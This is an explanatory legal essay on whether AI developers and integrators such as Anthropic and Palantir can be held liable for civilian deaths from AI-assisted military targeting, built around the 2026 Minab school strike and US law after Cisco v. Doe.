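# Legal accountability of AI firms for harm to foreign civilians from military use of their systems

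## How can an AI company be involved in a strike that kills civilians abroad?

Armed forces now buy artificial intelligence from commercial firms and use it to find and rank targets. When a strike planned with these tools kills civilians in another country, the victims' families may seek redress under American tort law, European corporate due diligence rules, export controls or the criminal law of complicity. All of these treat the company that built the software differently from the state that fired the weapon. Much of the argument in 2026 has concerned one event in southern Iran.

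On 28 February 2026, the first day of the joint American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike had hit the building with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Within two weeks, a preliminary assessment had put the United States at fault, an American official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). The site once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images analysed by the Washington Post show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The American government has not formally accepted blame, although an official told the Associated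 Press that the military had evidence of the strike almost at once (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The death toll is still disputed. The UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, 120 of them children. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to the television station KEYT. These counts range from 156 to 182, and no published American finding settles the matter.

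The part that AI played is less certain still. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have openly said the Maven Smart System helped identify targets across the campaign, which hit more than 13,000 targets in its first 38 days. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning that it gathers data and proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides. The data company Palantir builds it, and since late 2024 it has incorporated Claude, a language model from the AI developer Anthropic. None of this shows what happened at Minab. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, that Maven then listed it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, trusted the recommendations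 too much. In March, though, officials had told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. These accounts could both be true if the software worked as designed but relied on outdated records. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) says bad data probably explains the strike. It is not publicly known whether Claude played any part in selecting the school.

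The official investigation could answer much of this, but the Pentagon has not released it. A general from outside Central Command reviewed the strike and submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent, and Central Command has held it since. An official told KEYT that the delay was due to the need for further investigation, because the failures went back years and ran through several layers. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By then the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a defence bill that would restrict Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he releases them. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials intended to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November. As of 26 November, the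 report was still unpublished, according to O'Connor.

### From the model to the missile

The chain from an AI laboratory to a strike runs through the model developer, the cloud host, the integrator, the military analyst, the commander and the weapon. Control and knowledge are distributed differently along this chain, which causes many of the legal difficulties.

The developer trains a general-purpose model and shapes which requests it refuses, how readily it admits uncertainty, and which uses the contract allows. It can also decline to sell the model. The developer does not choose the data that a military customer feeds in, and once the model runs on a classified network, the developer may not see the questions or the answers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran, adding that a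 human had made the final call, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). His ignorance is plausible, but it could also help Anthropic legally, since several legal tests depend on what a company knew. A military can also switch developers. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over its refusal to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to OpenAI and others.

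The cloud host supplies the servers. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies on Amazon's infrastructure. A host controls customers' accounts and capacity and can suspend both. It can see how much computing and storage a customer uses, but it does not normally read what the customer stores. When Microsoft examined the Israeli military's use of its cloud in 2025, it found enough in its own business records, without reading the customer's content, to cut off some services to one unit.

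The integrator builds other firms' models into a military system, and at Minab that firm was Palantir. Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Users can list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. The system then proposes which unit should strike and with what munition. After an attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. An integrator therefore has a lot of influence over design choices that bear directly on civilian deaths, including how prominently the screen shows a record's age, whether a warning stops the process or is only displayed, and how many clicks it takes to turn a suggestion into an order. It usually knows more than any other company in the chain about how the customer works, but it builds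 what the customer orders. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries seldom ask for features that prevent such harm and so do not get them.

Military analysts maintain the target records and can compare them with recent images, which in Minab's case would have shown a school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly issued alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them to save time. Bloomberg's sources added that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. By Crootof's account, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people for such work under the previous administration, before Hegseth's department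 eliminated the posts.

The commander approves the strike and is the last person able to refuse it. But the commander often sees a summary prepared by other people and programs, and may have little time to question it. According to Bloomberg, work on target lists that took hours in earlier wars took minutes with Maven. Critics told a hearing in Washington in September that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People also tend to defer to a machine's conclusion even when their job is to check it, which is called automation bias. Crootof gives an example from 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the ship's combat system had marked it with the icon of a fighter jet, which would have been half the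 size.

The weapon is the last step in a strike. A cruise missile flies to the coordinates its operators enter and cannot detect that a base has become a school. Its manufacturer is responsible for whether it flies accurately, and nothing suggests that the missiles at Minab went off course.

### An unlawful strike and a tragic mistake

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian buildings from military ones, and to take feasible precautions before they attack. The United States has never ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these precautions in detail, but it accepts the basic duty to take them.

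A civilian death does not by itself prove a breach of the laws of war. An attacker who strikes a school after proper checks, reasonably believing it is a barracks, has broken no rule. If the attacker skipped feasible checks, the same mistake can be a violation for which the state is responsible. A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind in an individual. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, covers people who *intentionally* direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects. In the 2003 *Galić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient, but not simple negligence.

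Observers have placed Minab at different points on this scale. President Trump has said that nobody did it "on purpose". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a March statement, treats the reliance on outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. If CNN's sources are right about the bypassed warnings, the argument for recklessness is much stronger, but the people who bypassed them may have had reasons recorded only in the unpublished report.

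The classification matters to companies as well as to soldiers. Aiding and abetting means helping someone else commit a wrong, so a claimant who accuses a software firm of it must first show that the military committed one. A claimant who alleges that the firm designed its product carelessly does not have to show this.

### Why victims look to companies at all

The United States is the obvious defendant, but it can be sued for damages only if it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives consent for the negligence of federal employees, but excludes claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war and claims arising in a foreign country. Together these exclusions cover nearly every strike abroad. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the second exclusion depends on where the injury occurred, not on where officials made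 the decision. It would therefore not help a family from Minab to show that somebody approved the target at Central Command's headquarters in Florida. Suing an individual officer for negligence does not help either, because a 1988 statute substitutes the United States as defendant and the same exceptions apply.

Relatives of the passengers sued after the *Vincennes* destroyed the airliner. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims under the combat exception, although Congress had declared no war. Compensation came only through diplomacy, when the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice.

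The Foreign Claims Act lets the military pay foreigners for deaths, injuries and damage that its personnel cause abroad, in a road accident for instance, but it excludes losses from combat. Condolence payments cover some of those losses. The military makes them as gifts, without admitting fault, and nobody has a legal right to them. Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for these payments. A local commander must first judge the recipient friendly to the United States, which is a hard test for a family whose country the United States is bombing. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military paid about $6,000 for each person killed.

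*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that an early version of Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two farm labourers died, and a third man, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

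A company, by contrast, has a home address, assets and no sovereign immunity of its own. A lawsuit against it might also force the release of documents that the Pentagon will not publish. Crootof doubts that companies are as exposed to liability as this suggests. She describes military contractors as protected from product liability, leaving taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians to bear the consequences of defects. How far that protection extends to software is an open question in American tort law.

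### What a claimant needs

The law can hold a company responsible in three ways. Under civil responsibility, a person the company has wronged can sue to make it pay compensation or stop the wrong. Under regulatory responsibility, a public authority supervises the company's conduct and can order changes, refuse licences or impose fines. Under criminal responsibility, a prosecutor can ask a court to convict and punish the company or its executives.

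Victims who sue need five things, and the lack of any one of them is fatal.

1. *A court with power over the company.* American courts can generally hear claims against a firm in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. A foreign court usually needs some local connection, such as a subsidiary or harm on its own territory.

2. *A cause of action.* This is a legal rule that entitles a person to sue for a given wrong, as distinct from the court's power to hear the case. International humanitarian law mostly lacks one: it binds the parties to a conflict, but it seldom gives a bereaved parent a claim for damages in a domestic court.

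3. *A defendant without immunity.* The company must not be able to borrow the government's protection, which American contractors often try to do.

4. *Proof that the company contributed to the harm.* At Minab the claimant would have to trace a line from a particular product to the choice of that building, through classified records and several human decisions.

5. *An enforceable remedy.* Iranian courts have issued judgments against the United States worth more than $290 billion, according to Press TV's *Iran's $290bn legal offensive* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster. A civil court in Tehran has now held its first hearing for the Minab families, as Press TV's *'They never came home'* (2026) reported on 30 November. The United States can ignore such rulings as long as its property stays out of Iran's reach, and a software company with nothing in Iran could do the same. American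 courts are unlikely to lend a hand: in *Bank Melli Iran v. Pahlavi* (1995) a federal appeals court refused to enforce Iranian judgments against the late Shah's sister because she could not have expected a fair trial there. The Iranian government says that it has also submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026). A judgment from one of those courts would be far easier to collect.

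## Can foreign civilians still sue under the Alien Tort Statute?

Since 23 June 2026, foreign civilians have almost certainly been unable to sue under the Alien Tort Statute (ATS) over a military strike. The ATS is one sentence from the Judiciary Act of 1789, the law that set up the lower federal courts. From 1980 foreigners used it to sue in American courts over torture, killing and forced labour abroad. They sued companies, among others, for allegedly helping governments commit these abuses. The Supreme Court closed the statute to nearly all such claims in *Cisco v. Doe*, a case about surveillance software. Lawyers still dispute one remaining use, which could get a foreign family into federal court but would not supply a cause of action.

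### Jurisdiction without a claim

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Tort Statute (ATS)* (2018), the statute covers only civil actions brought by foreigners for torts that violate a US treaty or international law, which the drafters of 1789 called the law of nations.

Congress passed the Alien Tort Statute to avoid diplomatic trouble. In 1784 a man assaulted the French diplomat François Barbé-Marbois in Philadelphia, and Pennsylvania had to prosecute him because the national government had no court of its own to try him. A few years later a New York constable entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. The statute let foreigners bring such complaints in federal court.

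The Alien Tort Statute (ATS) contains no cause of action, and in 1789 nobody thought it needed one. Judges then believed that they discovered the common law rather than made it, and the common law already treated some breaches of international law as wrongs. American courts later abandoned that view of the common law. A modern ATS claimant therefore has to find a cause of action elsewhere, and for more than forty years the main dispute was whether judges could supply one. The problem surfaced slowly because hardly anyone used the statute. By Hathaway's count in *Nestlé USA, Inc. v. Doe and Cargill, Inc. v. Doe*, courts published fewer than two dozen opinions under it before 1980.

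### From *Filartiga* to *Nestlé*

In 1976 a police officer in Paraguay tortured 17-year-old Joelito Filártiga to death, and his family later found the officer living in Brooklyn. In *Filartiga v. Pena-Irala* (1980) the federal appeals court in New York let them sue. It reasoned that torture by a state official violates international law, and that the ATS lets federal courts hear claims based on rights that international law already recognises. The family won about $10.4 million but never collected it. *The Rise and Fall of the Alien Tort Statute* (Vladeck, 2026) recounts how many other victims brought similar suits and how academics argued bitterly over whether judges should enforce unwritten international law at all.

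The Supreme Court first interpreted the statute in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the case that also settled how the Federal Tort Claims Act treats injuries abroad. The US Drug Enforcement Administration believed that a Mexican doctor, Humberto Álvarez Machaín, had taken part in the torture of one of its agents. In 1990 it arranged for a group of Mexicans, including José Francisco Sosa, to seize him and bring him to Texas. After his acquittal, Álvarez sued Sosa for arbitrary detention and lost. The justices agreed that the ATS creates no causes of action, but a majority left judges a narrow power to create them, subject to a two-step test:

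1. The rule of international law had to be as definite and as widely accepted as the three offences that the English jurist William Blackstone had listed in 1769. These were the violation of safe conducts (official promises of safe passage), the infringement of ambassadors' rights, and piracy.
2. The court had to judge whether it was wise to allow the claim, given the risks to foreign policy and the fact that Congress had not acted.

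Álvarez failed at the first step, because no rule that definite prohibited a detention of less than a day.

*Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) restricted the statute's use for conduct abroad. Residents of Ogoniland in Nigeria alleged that Shell's parent companies and their Nigerian subsidiary had helped Nigerian forces beat, kill and arrest people who opposed oil drilling. The Court applied the presumption that American law does not apply abroad, and dismissed the claim because all the relevant conduct had taken place outside the United States. It left some room for claims that "touch and concern" American territory strongly enough.

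In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories accused a Jordanian bank of handling money for the attackers, partly through its New York branch. The Court held that foreign corporations cannot be sued under the ATS.

In *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), six people from Mali said that traffickers had taken them as children to work on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. They sued Nestlé USA and Cargill, American companies that bought cocoa from such farms and gave the farmers money, tools and training. The Court held that general corporate activity in the United States, such as making business decisions at headquarters, was not enough to bring a case within the statute. Five justices also indicated that American corporations had no special protection from suit.

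Suits against companies that supplied armed forces fared poorly even when the statute was easier to use. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), an appeals court dismissed claims over Israel's use of American bulldozers to demolish Palestinian homes, because the United States had paid for the bulldozers and a judgment would have questioned its foreign policy. A year later, another appeals court dismissed a suit by Vietnamese victims of Agent Orange against Dow Chemical and other manufacturers. The judges reasoned that international law clearly banned using poison against people, but that American forces had sprayed the herbicide to strip vegetation. A family from Minab would have had a similar problem, because deliberate attacks on civilians plainly violate international law, but it is much less clear that a failure to check old records breaks a rule definite enough for *Sosa*.

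*Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* (Batt, 2026) argues that technology firms were nonetheless more exposed than most other companies. The largest were American, so *Jesner* did not protect them, and their engineers could support abuses abroad from California, which made it easier for plaintiffs to satisfy *Nestlé*.

### *Cisco v. Doe*

The plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2026, were practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party outlawed in 1999, and relatives of practitioners. In 2011 they sued Cisco, a Californian maker of network equipment, and two of its executives. According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, they alleged that the party wanted a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to track believers online, and that Chinese engineers could not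 build it. Cisco allegedly won the work after its executives expressed support for the campaign against Falun Gong. The plaintiffs alleged that its engineers in the United States then designed tools that identified individual believers from their patterns of internet use, and later added video surveillance that worked with facial recognition.

The police allegedly used the results to find people and coerce them. One plaintiff said that officers poured ice water on him and confronted him with traces of his emails and of a website he had created anonymously (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, 2026). In a 2008 presentation reviewed by the Associated Press, Cisco said its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web (Sherman, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*,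 2026). The allegations were never tested at trial because the case reached the Supreme Court on a motion to dismiss.

The Falun Gong case came closer than any earlier ATS case to what an integrator does for a military. In both, a company builds software that sorts data to identify people or places, and a state uses force based on the results. But the Falun Gong plaintiffs could allege that the company knew and endorsed its customer's unlawful purpose, an advantage that a family from Minab would lack.

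A trial court dismissed the suit in 2014. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it in 2023, holding that aiding and abetting was well enough established in international law to support a claim. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that courts may not create any new causes of action for violations of international law. It could have ruled more narrowly that the ATS does not extend to those who merely assist. The broader ruling also disposed of the claim over Cisco's alleged assistance, because a defendant cannot be liable for aiding a wrong for which no one can sue.

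Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, gave two reasons. First, suits under the ATS almost always require a judge to examine what a foreign state or its people did, even when the defendant is American, and she found it hard to imagine a new claim that a court could safely call harmless to foreign relations. Second, the separation of powers leaves it to Congress to create causes of action, and the Constitution specifically gives Congress the power to define offences against the law of nations.

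*Sosa* had treated both concerns as grounds for caution. Barrett argued that later decisions had turned that caution into a prohibition, since the Court now refuses to create a damages remedy if there is even one sound reason to think that Congress might not want it. In her view, there will always be such a reason in an ATS case. She added that Congress had already provided a remedy in the Torture Victim Protection Act, and that the Supreme Court had never created a cause of action under *Sosa*. She concluded that the class of suitable cases was "a null set".

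The majority left alone the torts that correspond to Blackstone's three offences, but none of them fits an ordinary air strike. A strike ordered by a government is not piracy, which is robbery at sea without any state's authority. A claimant might have an argument if a strike killed a foreign ambassador, or civilians travelling under an American promise of safe passage. Even then, the presumption against claims over conduct abroad would be an obstacle.

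Sotomayor, writing for herself and Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. Barrett described the decision as correcting a prediction that had not come true and did not mention *stare decisis*, the principle that courts should follow their own precedents. Sotomayor also asked why judges may recognise three unwritten claims but not a fourth. Barrett replied that lawyers in 1789 thought judges found those three in existing law, whereas a modern court would be inventing a new one.

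That reply leaves some early history unexplained. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, and Edmund Randolph, the attorney general, each advised that foreigners could sue under the ATS over slaves whom Americans had abducted from Spanish Florida and French Haiti. These incidents did not involve safe conducts, ambassadors or piracy, and the majority did not discuss them.

Despite that disagreement, lawyers on both sides read the result the same way. Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, concludes that foreign plaintiffs can no longer rely on the ATS for human rights claims. Cope's *U.S. Supreme Court Deals Final Blow to Corporate Human Rights Accountability* (2026), written for a digital rights group that had filed briefs in the case, concludes that they can no longer use it to bring such claims against technology companies unless Congress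 passes a new law.

### The Abu Ghraib verdict

The decision soon undid a judgment against CACI Premier Technology, a contractor for the American military. Between October and December 2003, CACI interrogators and American soldiers abused detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The abuse included sexual assault, attacks with dogs and prolonged stress positions, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026). Some of the detainees sued in Virginia in 2008 with 20 causes of action. After sixteen years and five appeals, only two ATS claims remained, for conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. In 2024 a jury awarded Suhail Al Shimari, Salah Al-Ejaili and Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e $14 million each, of which $11 million was punitive.

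On 12 March 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and several neighbouring states, affirmed the verdict two to one. The majority found that the presumption against claims over conduct abroad did not apply, because the United States had controlled the prison through its occupation authority. It added that CACI's hiring and its attempted cover-up had taken place in America.

The court also rejected several defences that a military AI supplier would be likely to raise. CACI could not share the government's immunity because it had not shown that the government authorised the acts. The argument that courts must stay out of military decisions also failed, because judges may decide whether conduct was lawful even where they may not decide whether it was reasonable. State secrets had not prevented CACI from defending itself. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law,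 did not defeat the claims because they rested on federal law. An AI developer would have a stronger claim to immunity than CACI, since the military normally approves the software it buys and chooses how to use it.

This reasoning is no longer binding. After *Cisco*, the Fourth Circuit asked both sides for new briefs. CACI (2026) argued that the courts had never had jurisdiction over the case. The three men replied, in *Suhail Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology Inc* (2026), that the Supreme Court had preserved claims for torts "corresponding to" Blackstone's offences, and that theirs corresponded to piracy. They said that CACI, like pirates, had acted cruelly, for profit, without a sovereign's authorisation and beyond the reach of any foreign sovereign. The Fourth Circuit had given this argument some support in March, when it called the defendants "modern-day pirates", according to the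 Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

The Fourth Circuit rejected the piracy argument on 28 August in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026). In a short unsigned opinion, the judges vacated their March decision, said that *Cisco* had "effectively overruled" the *Sosa* framework, and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, who had dissented in March, wrote in a concurrence that the plaintiffs had never pleaded piracy, and that piracy consists of robbery on the high seas, while Abu Ghraib involved neither. If torture on land counted as piracy, he reasoned, so would every modern human rights violation, and *Cisco* would have no effect. He also thought that the relevant conduct had taken place abroad.

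The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights responded that no ruling could change what the jury had found. Their case also shows a weakness in Barrett's foreign policy argument. The people who ran Abu Ghraib were American, so the court did not have to condemn a foreign government. The Fourth Circuit had also concluded in March that turning the victims away would damage foreign relations more than hearing their case. A suit over Minab would not require condemning a foreign government either, but it would ask a judge to assess an American military operation against Iran within months or years of the event.

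### Why the Torture Victim Protection Act does not help

The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 (TVPA) contains the express cause of action that the ATS lacks. It lets victims of torture, and the representatives of people killed extrajudicially, claim damages from those responsible. Both Americans and foreigners can use it. But a family suing a company that supplied the American military would fail on several independent grounds.

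Only a human being can be sued under the Torture Victim Protection Act. In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), relatives of a man who had allegedly died under torture by Palestinian intelligence officers sued the Palestinian Authority and the Palestine Liberation Organization. The Supreme Court held that "individual" in the Act means a natural person, so neither an organisation nor a company can be liable.

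The defendant must also have acted under the actual or apparent authority of a foreign nation. American officers who approve a strike act under American authority, as do the engineers who support them. American officials sent Maher Arar, a Canadian, to Syria, where interrogators tortured him. The appeals court ruled against him on this point in *Arar v. Ashcroft* (2009), holding that he had not adequately alleged that the American officials acted under Syrian authority.

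Victims might instead sue a company's executives personally, at least where the customer is a foreign military. The other half of *Cisco* concerned such a suit. One of the Falun Gong plaintiffs, an American citizen, had sued two Cisco executives under the TVPA for aiding and abetting his torture. The Act applies to a person who "subjects" another to torture or extrajudicial killing. Barrett concluded that this does not cover aiding and abetting, because the verb requires a causal connection between the torturer and the victim and because Congress names aiding and abetting when it wants to cover it. The vote on this point was eight to one, though Jackson, joined by Kagan, rejected part of the reasoning.

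Sotomayor, alone on this issue, thought that an informant who passes on sensitive information so that a torturer can exploit the victim's weaknesses has, in ordinary English, subjected the victim to torture. Her example is close to what the Golden Shield allegedly did. The majority accepted that the Act still covers a person who orders torture, and all parties agreed that it covers a commander who fails to prevent it, but a software executive does neither. Batt expects that in virtually every case technology executives will be at least as remote from the violence as Cisco's were.

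An air strike on a school mistaken for a barracks also does not fit the Act's definition of an extrajudicial killing, which must be "deliberated". Even the foreign commander who orders a strike may be protected from suit. In *Matar v. Dichter* (2009), Palestinians sued a former head of Israel's security service over the 2002 bombing of an apartment building in Gaza City, and an appeals court held that he was immune.

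### The question the Ninth Circuit still has to answer

The Supreme Court sent *Cisco* back to the Ninth Circuit, where the plaintiffs are trying to revive the state-law claims in their original complaint for assault, battery and false imprisonment. When the trial judge dismissed the international claims in 2014, he used his discretion not to keep the state claims in federal court. The plaintiffs now argue that he had no such discretion, because the ATS itself gives federal courts jurisdiction over the state claims. Both sides filed briefs on 2 September 2026, and no ruling had appeared by early December.

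The argument relies on the statute's original distinction between granting jurisdiction and creating a cause of action. *Cisco* removed the judge-made cause of action but reaffirmed that the ATS grants jurisdiction. A foreigner who sues for battery is suing for a tort, and if the battery was also torture, it violated international law. On this reading, the claimant can bring a California cause of action in federal court.

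The constitutional question is harder, because Article III limits the kinds of case that federal courts may hear. The plaintiffs argue that their claims arise under federal law because a judge must first decide, as a federal question, whether the tort violated international law. They compare their claims to those in *Verlinden v. Central Bank of Nigeria* (1983), in which the Supreme Court let federal courts hear non-federal claims against foreign states because a federal statute on immunity governed the threshold question. Their fallback is "protective jurisdiction", a theory the Supreme Court has never adopted, under which Congress may open federal courts to state-law claims to protect an important federal policy.

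Cisco answers that the plaintiffs gave up the argument by not making it in the trial court, and that reviving the state claims would go beyond the Supreme Court's instructions. It distinguishes *Verlinden* by arguing that the immunity statute contains substantive rules and the ATS does not. It also contends that the plaintiffs are using state law to seek what the Supreme Court has just refused them, a private suit in federal court for violations of international law. It does not dispute that the plaintiffs' reading fits the words of the statute.

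In *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026), William Dodge, a law professor who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, argues that the ATS obviously covers torts under state and foreign law because its text does not limit where the cause of action comes from. In 1789 an ambassador's claim for assault would have rested on the common law, whose modern equivalent is state common law. He argues that sending such cases to state courts would bring back the situation the First Congress wanted to end.

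He also points to a constitutional basis that neither side raised. Article III extends to disputes between American citizens and foreigners, which would support the claims against Cisco as a Californian company. Several academic critics of human rights litigation have read the ATS this way, and so has Justice Neil Gorsuch, who was in the *Cisco* majority.

Dodge has the better argument on the text, but the outcome is hard to predict. Quattlebaum wrote in his *Al Shimari* concurrence that Blackstone's three torts are now the only claims possible under the ATS. He had no state-law claims before him, and the Ninth Circuit does not have to follow him, but other judges may well share his instinct.

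A victory for the plaintiffs would matter less to a family from Minab than the effort suggests, because a separate statute already lets foreigners sue American companies in federal court when more than $75,000 is at stake. That statute generally doesn't apply when there are foreigners on both sides, for instance if the family also sues a foreign executive, and the family could then use the ATS instead. Under either statute, the family would be relying on state law and would face the preemption defence that CACI could not use against a federal claim.

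### What the suits achieved

*Has the Alien Tort Statute Made a Difference?* (Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle, 2022) provides the best evidence on what victims have lost. By its count, which Sotomayor cited, claimants had filed about 300 ATS suits in the statute's history. Of these, 52 succeeded and courts dismissed 248. More than a third of those dismissals were because the plaintiff had not identified a violation that met *Sosa*'s first step. Filings fell steeply after *Kiobel*.

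Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle found that plaintiffs generally gained little materially, even when they succeeded, but valued the chance to be heard and to draw attention to what had happened to them. They also found that the ATS and other existing tools had proved inadequate against companies that contribute to abuses.

Few plaintiffs won a final judgment, but many more settled, some for millions of dollars. The figures are incomplete because some agreements are confidential. *Solving the Settlement Puzzle in Human Rights Litigation* (Aceves, 2022) examines both public and confidential settlements, and notes that little published data exists and that lawyers have no formal standards for advising victims on whether to accept an offer.

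Barrett and Sotomayor disagreed about what the settlements showed. Barrett thought that ending the prospect of liability would give defendants clarity, while Sotomayor saw nothing objectionable in companies agreeing to compensate victims of terrible acts. Both assumed that a claim could have value without reaching a jury.

### What Congress would have to enact

After the *Cisco* ruling, a lawyer for the Falun Gong plaintiffs said that it was now up to Congress, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Ends Suit Alleging Cisco Helped China Pursue Falun Gong* (2026). Hathaway (2021) had already urged Congress, after *Nestlé*, to make American citizens and corporations accountable for human rights violations, including those they commit abroad. In 2022 Senators Dick Durbin and Sherrod Brown introduced the Alien Tort Statute Clarification Act, which would have extended the statute to conduct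 abroad by defendants who were American or present in the United States. It did not pass, and it would no longer be enough, because it dealt with the statute's reach at a time when judges could still supply the cause of action.

A new act would have to expressly undo each of the Supreme Court's decisions. It would need to create a right to sue, allow suits against corporations, cover aiding and abetting, and apply to conduct abroad. To help people harmed by American forces, it would have to drop the Torture Victim Protection Act's requirement that the defendant acted under foreign authority. It would also have to list which violations of the law of war count, and state whether recklessness is enough or the attacker must have meant to hit civilians. It would need to override the defences that contractors draw from the government's immunity, because otherwise most suits over military software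 would probably end early.

Congress has already put most of these clauses in other laws. Since 2016 the Anti-Terrorism Act has expressly covered some forms of aiding and abetting, and the main trafficking statute reaches certain conduct abroad and companies that knowingly profit from forced labour. Arnold & Porter lists both among the laws plaintiffs may now turn to. Neither would help the Minab families. Only American nationals and their heirs can sue under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which also excludes acts of war, and the trafficking statute covers only trafficking and forced labour.

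Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle suggested legally requiring companies to look for and prevent abuses connected with their business, instead of relying on victims to sue afterwards. European legislators have taken that approach, but Congress has not. In July, Batt saw little sign that Congress was ready to let victims of abuses abroad sue American technology companies.

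## Can they sue under ordinary American tort law?

A foreign family can sue an American software company for negligence just as an American family can, and *Cisco* did not change that right. Defences that federal judges had created for military contractors usually stopped such suits. On 22 April 2026, two months before *Cisco*, the Supreme Court rejected the broadest of these defences. But the claimant was an American soldier injured by a Taliban bomber, and it is unclear how far the ruling helps a foreign civilian injured by an American missile.

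### Claims and courts

State law supplies the cause of action that the ATS lacks, and several kinds of claim fit a strike planned with software. Negligence is the simplest. The family must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the death. It is debatable whether a software firm owes any duty to strangers its customer might bomb. State courts often ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and an attack on the wrong building is a readily foreseeable failure of targeting software.

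A design claim concerns the product more than the company's behaviour. In many states the family would have to describe a reasonable alternative design, such as a screen that blocks a target until someone has rechecked an old record, and show that it would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. A failure-to-warn claim alleges that the company didn't disclose a danger it knew or should have known about. The warning would have gone to the military, so the family would need to show that it would have changed what an analyst did. Wrongful death statutes let close relatives claim for their own losses when such a wrong kills someone.

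The family could file in a state court where the company is at home, such as Delaware, where both Anthropic and Palantir are incorporated, or go straight to federal court under the statute that covers disputes between foreigners and Americans. In practice the company can often choose the court, because federal law lets a defendant move a state case to federal court if it concerns work done under federal direction. In *Chevron USA v. Plaquemines Parish*, five days before the contractor ruling, the Supreme Court applied that right to suits over wartime contracts. *Supreme Court Narrows “Battlefield Preemption” for Government Contractors* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, predicts that fewer of these cases will stay in state court. The move changes the judge and the jury pool, but a federal court would still apply state tort law.

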